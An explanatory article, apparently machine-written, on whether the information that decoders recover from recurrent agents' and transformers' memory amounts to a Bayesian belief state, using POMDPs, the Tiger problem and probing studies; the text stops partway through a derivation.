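# Does decodable information in an agent's memory amount to a belief state?

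## Hidden states, beliefs and decoders

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its environment, chooses actions, and receives a numerical reward for what follows. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Many environments are partially observable, meaning that the agent's current observation leaves out something that matters for what it should do. For example, a camera cannot see round a corner, and two corridors in one building can look exactly alike, which is called perceptual aliasing. An agent in such an environment has to remember, and many current agents do so by carrying a long list of numbers, the activations of a neural network, from one time step to the next.

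Researchers often find that the numbers in an agent's memory contain information about things the agent cannot see. For example, a small separate model called a decoder can take these numbers from an agent in a maze and predict where the agent is, although no single observation gives its position. In the theory of decisions under uncertainty, a belief is the probability of each possibility, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. The decoder could succeed because the agent's memory contains such probabilities, but it could also succeed because the memory contains a single best guess, a summary good enough for acting, or only a record of past observations from which the decoder itself works out the position.

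### The partially observable decision problem

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra connected operations research on it with work in artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998).

At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, gives a reward with expected value $R(s,a)$, and emits an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent receives the observations but not the state, and the hidden state is the part of $s$ that it does not observe. The agent's history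 at time $t$ is the full sequence of observations and actions up to then. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step of delay.

The model has no special category of information-gathering actions. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action both changes the world and gives the agent information. A robot that stops to ask the way loses time, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor was a dead end.

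An agent that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Keeping its whole history would preserve all the information it has observed, but that history grows with every step. A shorter summary would be more practical if it let the agent act as well as the full history would allow.

### The Bayes filter

One such summary is the belief, the posterior probability distribution over states given the history. Write $b(s)$ for the probability of state $s$. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

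$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives a prediction by spreading the old probabilities over the states the action could have led to. Multiplying by $O$ then corrects the prediction, raising the probabilities of states that make the observation likely and lowering the others. The denominator only rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. This procedure is the Bayes filter, and an ideal observer is a computation that runs it exactly, with the task's true probabilities.

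Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the filter with a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent in place. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells, so its initial belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). When it moves east, the prediction step gives (0.067, 0.3, 0.333, 0.3). The agent does not see the goal, so the filter sets the third entry to zero and rescales the rest, giving (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The second and fourth cells were equally likely after the first move, and the fourth is now the most likely, even though the agent observed the same thing both times.

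After the first move, the belief has two equal peaks with an impossible cell between them. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that uncertainty often takes this form. Their example is an office robot that is almost certain to be in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Averaging the two floors would place the robot between the fifth and the sixth, where it almost certainly is not.

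### Why the belief is enough

The belief is a sufficient statistic for control, meaning that an agent that knows only the belief can act as well as one that knows the whole history. The argument works backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, the expected reward for an action is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, so each action has the same expected reward after any two histories that lead to the same belief. With two steps left, the agent must also consider what it will observe next and what it will then believe. The formula above gives both from the current belief and the action alone. The best achievable expected total therefore still depends only on the belief, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps. One can treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observable decision problem, and an optimal policy for that problem is also optimal for the original one.

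The belief is sufficient for optimal control but not necessary. *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future* (Lambrechts, 2025) defines a summary $f$ of the history as sufficient for optimal control if the best policy based only on $f$ achieves as high a return as the best policy based on the full history. The belief meets this definition, but so does the full history itself, and a summary much coarser than the belief may also meet it.

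Exact filtering also requires the true transition and observation probabilities, which an agent learning by trial and error is not given. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, note that exact filtering is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. In such cases researchers approximate the belief, for instance with a particle filter, which represents the distribution by a set of sampled states.

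### Recurrent memory

In practice, agents learn their own summary. The simplest device is to feed the network the last few observations together, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as common practice for Atari games. A recurrent network has no fixed window. It keeps a vector of activations $m_t$ and updates it at every step from the previous vector and the newest input:

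$$m_t = u(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Training adjusts the function $u$ and the part of the network that turns $m_t$ into actions or reward predictions. LSTMs and GRUs, the best-known designs, add gates that control how much of the old vector each update keeps. Many papers call $m_t$ the network's "hidden state", but "memory" is clearer because "hidden state" can be confused with the hidden state of the environment.

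The equation for $m_t$ has the same form as the Bayes filter, in which the new belief is also a function of the previous belief, the last action and the new observation. Lambrechts and colleagues look for beliefs in recurrent memory because of this parallel and the sufficiency of the belief. Some papers use stronger wording. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes LSTMs and GRUs as "implicit belief state estimators", and *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), which proposes a different account, calls belief tracking the standard reading of recurrent memory. The parallel is weak evidence by itself, because a memory that only added each new observation to a list would satisfy the same equation.

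### How a decoder works

To find out what a memory contains, a researcher runs the agent in a simulator and records two things at each step: the memory $m_t$ and the quantity of interest, which the simulator provides but the agent is not given. The researcher then fits a second model, the decoder, to predict the quantity from the memory, and scores it on held-out recordings. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) call this method a "glass-box" evaluation in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*. The agent must not learn from the decoder's training, so they block the decoder's error signal from flowing back into the agent's network. The decoder may be a linear map or a neural network. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) uses a small network to read out position and orientation and a convolutional one to draw a top-down map.

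A decoder's target can be the true hidden state or the belief that an ideal observer would have computed from the same history. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) used both targets in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*. They trained GRU networks of 50 units to predict future reward in simulated versions of two conditioning tasks from experiments on mice. In both tasks, a reward followed an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, except that 10% of trials in the second task had no reward. During the wait in the second task, the network's inputs therefore did not show whether a reward was still coming. The researchers divided each task into 25 states, one for each 200-millisecond step in a phase of the trial, and computed the exact belief over them. They did not train the networks to match this belief.

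For one score, Hennig and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 50 activations to the 25 probabilities of the belief, using one session of 1,000 trials, and tested it on a second session. The map's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the beliefs that it reproduced, averaged 0.61 in the first task and 0.67 in the second. The same procedure gave 0.38 and 0.41 for untrained networks, which have random weights, so more than half of each score did not depend on training.

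For the other score, they trained a decoder to assign a probability to each of the 25 states, with the true state as its target. The score was the decoder's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state, averaged over time steps. Confident mistakes lower this score sharply. The decoder with the best average score outputs the probability of each state given the memory. Even this decoder cannot score higher on average than the exact belief, because the memory is computed from the history. The decoders for the trained networks came close to this limit and did clearly better than those for the untrained networks.

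Lambrechts and colleagues use a more general score, mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the memory reduces uncertainty about the belief. They estimate it with another neural network. Mutual information reflects any dependence between the two, linear or not, so a high value does not indicate what form the information takes in the memory.

### The Tiger problem

The Tiger problem shows why it matters which quantity a decoder recovers. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) traces the problem to a 1994 paper by Cassandra and colleagues, and the version in Kaelbling and colleagues has become the usual one. An agent faces two closed doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears the tiger on the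 correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger placed at random again.

Before any listening the belief is 50/50, and opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. The probability that it is there becomes 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Now suppose it hears "left" a second time. The probability rises to

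$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

and opening the right-hand door is worth +6.7. The best guess is the same after one sound as after two: the tiger is on the left. After one sound, though, the agent should go on listening, and after two it should open the door.

Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policies. With a single decision left, listening is best whenever the probability of "left" is between 0.10 and 0.90. When there is no fixed end and later rewards are discounted, an agent that starts from 50/50 should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Ignoring the discount, this rule earns about +4.0 per tiger after subtracting the penalties for listening. An agent whose action was a fixed function of its best guess could not follow this rule, because it would have to either listen forever or open a door after the first sound,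 which averages −7.5 including the listening penalty.

The rule uses only the agent's lead, which is the number of times it has heard "left" minus the number of times it has heard "right", and no probabilities. This lead contains exactly the same information as the posterior. The tiger does not move while the agent listens, so the prediction step of the Bayes filter changes nothing, and each sound multiplies the odds in favour of the side heard by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. Each "left" therefore adds $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.735$ to the log-odds of "tiger on the left", and each "right" subtracts the same amount, so the log-odds are 1.735 times the lead.

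| Lead of "left" over "right" | Log-odds | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 1.735 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 3.469 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 5.204 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The Bayes filter is not linear in general, but Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that when each state has only one possible next state, a memory with a purely linear update can exactly reproduce the unnormalised logarithms of the belief. In a simple case, hearing "left, right, left" leaves the agent with the same belief as hearing "left" once.

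The probability depends on how reliable the agent's hearing is as well as on the count. If listening is right only 65% of the time, a lead of two corresponds to a probability of about 0.78 instead of 0.97, and Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should then wait for a lead of five. Converting the count into a probability requires the factor of 1.735, or 0.619 in the less reliable version, but an agent can act perfectly without making the conversion.

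### Three things a decoder might recover

A decoder applied to a Tiger agent's memory might recover a point estimate, a calibrated posterior, or a sufficient statistic for control. The usual scores do not always distinguish between these.

A point estimate is a guess, "left" or "right", without a level of confidence. Kaelbling and colleagues reject using the most probable state as the agent's summary of its past because it is "not sufficient in general". An agent that is lost may need to look for a landmark before it does anything else. Scoring a decoder by its percentage of correct answers tests mainly for the guess. In runs where the agent has listened exactly twice, a decoder that reads the full lead names the correct door 85% of the time. It is right in 97% of the cases in which the sounds agree and has to guess at random when they differ. A decoder for a memory that has kept only the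 latest sound is also right 85% of the time. The two memories therefore get the same score, although only the first would let the agent know when to stop listening.

Log-likelihood distinguishes the decoder with the full lead (−0.28) from the one with only the latest sound (−0.42), but calibration does not. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out true. The decoder with only the latest sound is calibrated, because it gives a probability of 0.85 every time and is right 85% of the time. To count as the belief, a probability has to be calibrated and also take account of everything relevant in the history.

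A sufficient statistic for control can carry less information than the posterior. An agent that follows the optimal rule meets only five values of the lead, from −2 to +2. If an experimenter made it listen to a third "left", the posterior would rise from 0.970 to 0.995, but the best action would be the same, so the agent would do just as well with a memory that stayed at +2. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such a policy as a graph, in which the agent keeps track of its current node and follows an arrow for each sound. They present this as a way to act without explicitly representing the belief, but a few lines later they call the current node "a sufficient representation of the current belief". Whether a five-valued counter qualifies as such a representation is a small version of the dispute about recurrent networks.

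An agent can also have something called a belief that does not affect its behavior. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) gives the Tiger problem to agents built on language models. An agent that kept a description of its belief in ordinary words behaved no differently from one that kept none. In a variant where sounds could not correct the agent's numerical belief, the probability stayed at 0.5, and the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes.

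Researchers interpret successful decoding in four ways. Some argue that training an agent to act well brings its memory closer to the belief, because good action depends on the belief. Sceptics answer that the memory may contain only a record of past observations, from which the decoder computes the probabilities. Others think agents keep only what control requires, which may be much less than the belief. Theorists define this requirement using information states, which are summaries of the history that predict the next reward and the next information state as well as the full history does. A fourth group holds that a memory counts as a belief only if each new observation changes it as the Bayes filter would change the posterior.

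## The view that agents trained to act well come to hold beliefs

The case for this view starts with training, before anyone fits a decoder. If an agent's score depends on facts it cannot observe, it gets the highest average score by weighing the possibilities by their probabilities. Training that keeps raising the score should therefore push the agent towards storing in memory the information that determines those probabilities.

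Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, developed this argument for memory-based meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many tasks drawn at random from a family. The network's weights stay fixed during a task, so any information it gains about that task must be stored in its memory. The network never observes which task it is facing, and Lambrechts and colleagues point out that this setting is a special kind of POMDP. The task's identity is a hidden state that stays the same throughout an episode.

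### From the training loss to Bayes' rule

In the simplest version, the network only makes predictions. The trainer draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, for example a coin with an unknown bias, and the task produces a sequence of observations $\tau$. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next observation. It then pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that occurred. If $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence, its average penalty is

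$$-\sum_{\theta} P(\theta) \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta) \log \pi(\tau) = -\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) \log \pi(\tau)$$

where $P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the sequence averaged over all the tasks. By a standard result in information theory, this penalty is lowest when $\pi$ equals $P$. A network that reaches the minimum therefore predicts the next observation $x_t$ from the earlier ones, $x_{<t}$, as follows:

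$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

Each task contributes its own prediction, weighted by the task's posterior probability given the observations so far. The trainer never computes this posterior. Sampling supplies the weights, because the tasks occur in exactly these proportions among training sequences that begin with $x_{<t}$.

A recurrent network's predictions depend on the past only through its memory. If the predictions are optimal after every history, two histories can lead to the same memory only if the optimal predictions are the same for both, now and after every possible continuation. The memory is then a sufficient statistic for prediction. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the optimal probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so the memory must keep the numbers of heads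 and tails but can drop their order. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM of 20 cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most. The points formed a lattice closely resembling the theoretical one, in which "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" lead to the same point.

The proofs of both steps assume that the network can compute the optimal predictor and that it attains the minimum loss. Ortega and colleagues assume that training finds this minimum, which they call "a very strong assumption" because the outcome depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the memory's capacity and the family of tasks. They add that the loss does not favour the smallest sufficient memory, so a network may keep extra information, and two training runs may produce differently organised memories. The memory updates may also go wrong on inputs unlike those in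 training, such as much longer sequences. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) provide some experimental support for the assumption in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, where they found that trained networks resembled Bayes-optimal agents in both behaviour and computational structure.

The argument may not require a designed family of tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network with finitely many memory states, given one endless stream of observations, must return to at least one of those states repeatedly. Each stretch between two visits then works like a sampled episode, and the hidden "task" is the state of the environment at the start of the stretch. The argument would then apply to an ordinary agent in a single partially observable world as well as to families of coins, although the trainer would have little control over what the network learned.

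The argument is weaker for agents that learn from reward. A predictor learns from observations that already have the right frequencies, but nobody can show an agent the optimal actions before it has found them. Ortega and colleagues describe a scheme in which the network estimates the future reward of each action while its choices shift gradually from random to the highest-valued action. If this process reaches the optimum, the agent's behaviour is Bayes-optimal by definition, and its memory must hold enough information to support that behaviour. The derivation does not show that anyone could recover the full posterior from the memory, so the claim that the memory comes to contain the belief is a conjecture that needs experiments.

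### Measuring beliefs in agents trained on reward

Lambrechts and colleagues tested the conjecture on networks that learn a Q-function, which gives the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action after a given history and then acts optimally. Training, which does not use the belief, compares each estimate with the reward that follows plus the discounted estimate at the next step, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

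They used five kinds of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU), the bistable recurrent cell (BRC) and its variant, the nBRC. They trained each kind four times on each task. At intervals during training, they let the agent act, computed the belief for each history, and estimated the mutual information between the belief and the agent's memory.

The first task was the T-Maze, a corridor with a junction at its far end. The first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down from the junction. All the cells between the start and the junction look the same, so the agent has to remember the first observation until it reaches the junction. The agent receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and a penalty of 0.1 for bumping into a wall or turning the wrong way. In the stochastic version, the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3 at each step.

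In the Mountain Hike, the agent walks across a mountainous map towards the summit. It observes only its altitude, and both the altitude readings and its movements are noisy. In the harder Varying Mountain Hike, the agent starts facing north, south, east or west at random and does not observe which. Positions on the map are continuous, so the researchers approximated the belief with a particle filter and gave the sampled positions directly to the network that estimated mutual information. In the T-Mazes they computed the belief exactly.

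In every task, mutual information and return, the total discounted reward, both rose during training. The correlations between the two, for all five cells together, were as follows:

| Task | What the agent is uncertain about | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | nothing | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | nothing | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, length 50 | position | 0.55 | 0.64 |
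| Mountain Hike | position | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | position and orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The cells that learned a task poorly also tended to have the least information about the belief. In the T-Mazes, for example, the LSTM performed poorly and had low mutual information. In the Varying Mountain Hike, return rose sharply as mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

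These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they pool measurements from all of training. Any two quantities that improve with practice will be correlated in such data, whether or not one depends on the other. The researchers also sampled histories from the agent's current policy, and an agent that has learned to walk down the corridor visits more positions than one that stays near the start. Its memory can then share more information with the belief simply because the belief varies more.

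An additional experiment addresses the second problem. For the GRU, Lambrechts and colleagues also measured mutual information on histories from policies with added randomness, up to one that acted entirely at random. A fully random policy acts the same way throughout training, yet the mutual information rose there too, so the change must have been in the memory. However, the mutual information was lower for more random policies, so the memory was most informative about the belief in the situations the trained agent usually met.

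### What the T-Maze measures

The highest scores came from the deterministic T-Maze. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 possible states, because the agent can be in 51 positions before it turns, in either of two mazes. An agent that follows the optimal policy visits these states equally often, so nothing can have more than $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits of information about the state. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits.

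In this maze, however, an ideal observer gives probability 1 to the true state at every step, because the first observation reveals which maze the agent is in and each move has a known result. The near-ceiling scores therefore show that the memory tracked the agent's position and the side of the treasure, but they do not show whether it can represent uncertainty.

Lambrechts and colleagues also found that no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return, and they conclude that optimal behaviour requires a minimum amount. In principle, though, the optimal policy in this maze needs only one bit. The agent moves right until it sees the junction and then turns towards the treasure, so it has to remember whether the treasure is up or down but can ignore how far it has come.

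The extra bits probably come from the training method. A network that learns a Q-function has to predict future reward, and discounting makes a distant treasure worth less. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth about 1.46 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction, so accurate predictions require the position. Lambrechts and colleagues write that the Q-function usually requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does. The 5-bit threshold is therefore a finding about networks that learned to act by learning values, and a network trained in another way might not need most of those bits.

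In the stochastic T-Maze, the agent can no longer tell how far along the corridor it is after some random moves, so the belief spreads over several cells. The best policies had at least 4.5 bits of mutual information. Uncertainty about its position affects the agent's expected reward but not its best action, which is still to move right until it sees the junction.

The Mountain Hike tasks come closer to supporting the view. The best direction depends on where the agent is. In the varying version it also depends on which way the agent faces, which the agent can work out only from how its altitude changes as it moves. To act well, the agent has to combine many noisy readings. The best policies in the ordinary Mountain Hike, with returns of about −20, had clearly higher mutual information on average than the rest. But these tasks have no known ceiling like the 6.67 bits of the T-Maze, so we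 can't tell how much of the belief was missing from the memory. We also can't tell from the total which part was present, since a memory containing only the centre of a belief would still share a good deal of information with it.

*Echo of Bayes: Learned Memory Functions Can Recover Belief States*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports a more direct measurement. The researchers studied recurrent networks trained on partially observable tasks in two environments where the researchers, but not the agent, had access to the true state. They reconstructed whole belief distributions from the networks' memory, and these closely matched the true ones in both environments. This shows more than the amount of shared information, because a close match between distributions includes how spread out they are. The researchers hypothesized that the networks implement approximate Bayesian inference. That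 is a claim about how memory changes from step to step, so reconstructing the belief at each separate step supports it only indirectly.

### Irrelevant variables

If training for reward brings the belief into memory, that training should favour the parts of the belief that affect reward. Lambrechts and colleagues checked this by adding variables that wander at random and have no effect on anything else. The agent received a noisy observation of each variable, so it could have tracked them with a Bayes filter, as it could its position.

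As the GRU networks learned in the T-Maze and the Mountain Hike, their mutual information with the belief about the relevant variables rose, and their mutual information with the belief about the irrelevant variables fell. These changes continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. The other cells generally behaved the same way, but in the T-Maze the BRC's information about the irrelevant variables did not fall. When there were four irrelevant variables, its information about the relevant ones did not rise either, and it never achieved a high return.

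This result is some of the best evidence for the view. A recurrent network takes in all its observations, so its memory may be informative about many things before any training. That alone would not explain why training increases the memory's information about some hidden variables and reduces it about others. The result also limits the view, since the agents came to hold beliefs about only some of the hidden variables.

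The loss was only partial. In the T-Maze with four irrelevant variables, the GRU's memory still had more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there is much more to know about four wandering variables. Lambrechts later summarised the finding by stating that the network's memory does not encode the belief about the irrelevant variable, which is a stronger claim than these measurements support. Capacity also matters, since Hennig and colleagues found that their reward-predicting networks encoded belief information only when they were large enough.

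### Why prediction requires more than reward

A network that predicts observations can discard less of the belief. In the Tiger problem, an agent can act optimally without distinguishing a lead of two from a lead of three, but the two leads give different probabilities for the next sound. With a lead of two for "left", the probability that the next sound comes from the left is 0.970 × 0.85 + 0.030 × 0.15, or about 0.829. With a lead of three, it is about 0.846. To predict as well as possible, the network must distinguish every value of the lead, and the lead determines the posterior.

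The same reasoning gives a general condition. The probability of any future sequence of observations is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{history}) = \sum_s b(s)\, P(\text{future} \mid s)$$

Suppose the hidden states' distributions over futures are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Different beliefs then always give different forecasts, and anyone who knew a perfect predictor's forecasts for the whole future could calculate the belief from them. A predictor does not need to distinguish hidden states that produce exactly the same futures. For an agent, the future must include what would follow each possible course of action, because some hidden states differ only in how they respond to actions the agent has not yet tried.

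Lambrechts presents a theorem by Subramanian and colleagues: if an agent updates its memory recurrently, and the memory predicts the next reward and observation for each action just as well as the full history does, then the memory is sufficient for optimal control. Such a memory would let the agent simulate every possible course of events. A memory can also be sufficient for optimal control without predicting this well, as the one-bit solution to the T-Maze shows. This is a reason to expect agents that also learn to predict to encode more of the belief. Consistent with this, *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) finds that adding a prediction objective to meta-learning agents that otherwise learn from reward brings their memory closer to the Bayes-optimal belief.

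Most systems trained on prediction learn only to predict the next observation. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this requires nearly as much as forecasting the whole future. One of its examples is a source that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, repeating forever. Suppose a predictor joins the sequence at an unknown point. If the first two digits it sees are "0, 1", the next one must be random. If they are "1, 0", the next one is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit is 0 with probability one half.

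The two cases lead to different predictions one step later. After "0, 1" and the random digit, the next digit is certain to be 0. After "1, 0" and another 0, it is certain to be 1. A recurrent network that had merged the two cases because they gave the same immediate prediction could not tell them apart at this point. To keep predicting the next digit optimally, the network has to preserve any difference that will affect a later prediction.

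For recurrent networks, this follows from an earlier theorem, but Shai and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers can use the activations from every earlier position in the sequence, so the transformer does not depend on a single memory vector carried forward. It could in principle recover a difference that it had not kept.

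### The geometry of beliefs in sequence predictors

Shai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol, or token. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. In these models, a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol with each transition. Because the researchers knew the transition probabilities of each hidden Markov model, they could compute the exact belief after any sequence.

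The first of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. When the researchers plotted the belief for every possible sequence, the points formed a fractal. They then recorded the transformer's residual stream, which at each position is a vector of 64 activations that every layer adds its output to. They fitted a linear map from these activations to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

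The researchers checked that the map had not created the pattern. The fractal appeared gradually over training, and the map's errors shrank as the transformer's predictions improved. A map fitted on 20% of the sequences worked almost as well on the other 80%. The researchers also shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, so that the target was still a fractal but no longer matched the inputs. A map fitted to this target sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

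In Mess3, beliefs that are far apart also tend to give different predictions for the next symbol, so the transformer might have represented only those predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give identical predictions for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) much more closely than distances between the next-bit predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). The belief was linearly readable only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. They had expected it to be missing from the last layer, where only the prediction for the next bit is needed.

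These results are stronger evidence for beliefs than a high score in the deterministic T-Maze, because the beliefs are uncertain and the fractal contains fine differences in confidence. The linear form of the representation is also a finding, since Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief linearly. Their experiments were small, however, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They also write that although the representations suggest some form of Bayesian updating, "we did not directly test this".

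Later work examines how a transformer could arrive at these representations. Simplex (2025), Shai's research group, describes a tension between the Bayes filter, which works step by step, and attention, which processes the positions of a sequence in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) modifies the equations for optimal prediction to respect the limits of attention. The modified equations account for the shapes that appear in the transformer's intermediate layers before the full belief geometry forms. That geometry does not seem to depend on the architecture, since researchers have also found it in recurrent networks.

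A larger difficulty is that the size of an exact belief grows quickly with the number of hidden objects. An exact joint belief about five objects, each with three possible states, requires $3^5 - 1 = 242$ independent numbers, while separate beliefs about each object require only $5 \times 2 = 10$. The separate beliefs lose no information if the objects are independent. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers settle on the 10-dimensional form even when the objects influence one another in a chain. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that if a joint belief about two interacting agents can be split into two separate beliefs, it can still be split after each update.

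Some results suggest that "belief over hidden states" is too narrow a description of what predictors learn. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on sequences whose most compact models use the mathematics of quantum theory, or a generalisation of it, instead of ordinary probabilities over a list of states. The networks found these compact models while running on ordinary computers. Each point in the resulting geometry corresponds to a probability distribution over all possible futures. The argument from prediction gives reason to expect this, because a network must separate histories with different futures to predict well, but it need not use the hidden states the researcher had in mind.

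The same thing is harder to establish for language models trained on ordinary text. For several kinds of data, *What Should Embeddings Embed* (2024) derives which information a good predictor should keep, including the posterior over hidden states when the data have them. Decoders recovered this information from language models more easily than content that seemed similarly difficult but that the theory did not predict. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for the triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in a language model's activations. But nobody can compute the correct belief after each word of natural text, so a shape that looks like a set of beliefs can't be checked against an exact posterior.

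## The view that the decoder may be supplying the belief

Sceptics accept that researchers can recover probabilities from an agent's memory, but doubt that the agent computed them. A decoder trained on thousands of recordings labelled with the true hidden state can learn how often each hidden state occurs with each pattern of memory. The agent may have only recorded its observations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this concern about language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They wrote that a flexible enough decoder with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its whole input.

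### What a decoder learns from the true states

Suppose a researcher trains a decoder to predict the true hidden state $S$ from the memory $M$. The decoder gives state $s$ the probability $q(s \mid m)$, and its average logarithmic penalty has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(S \mid M)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log P(S \mid M)] + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(\cdot \mid M)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid M)\big)\big]$$

Here $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The decoder affects only the divergence term, so training pushes $q(s \mid m)$ towards $P(s \mid m)$, the frequency of state $s$ among all moments when the agent's memory is $m$.

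A decoder that reaches this optimum is calibrated whatever the memory contains, because its probabilities are these frequencies. If a Tiger agent's memory were always zero, the best decoder would assign a 50% probability to "left" every time, and the tiger would be on the left half the time. The decoder would be perfectly calibrated, but its calibration would come entirely from the labels in its training data.

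Statisticians make the same separation for forecasts in general. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that any score a forecaster can optimise only by reporting the true probabilities splits into the uncertainty of the outcome, the forecast's power to tell cases apart, and its calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that correcting a forecaster's probabilities can remove the calibration error but cannot reduce the rest of the penalty. Training a decoder on true states makes this correction automatically.

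### How much the memory has lost

To test the memory, a researcher has to compare the decoder with an ideal observer, which knows the history $H$ and gives each state the probability $P(s \mid H)$. The agent computes its memory from the history, so the memory tells the ideal observer nothing new. The average divergence between the ideal observer's probabilities and the best possible decoder's is therefore

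$$\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(\cdot \mid H)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid M)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid M)}\right] = I(S;H) - I(S;M) = I(S;H \mid M)$$

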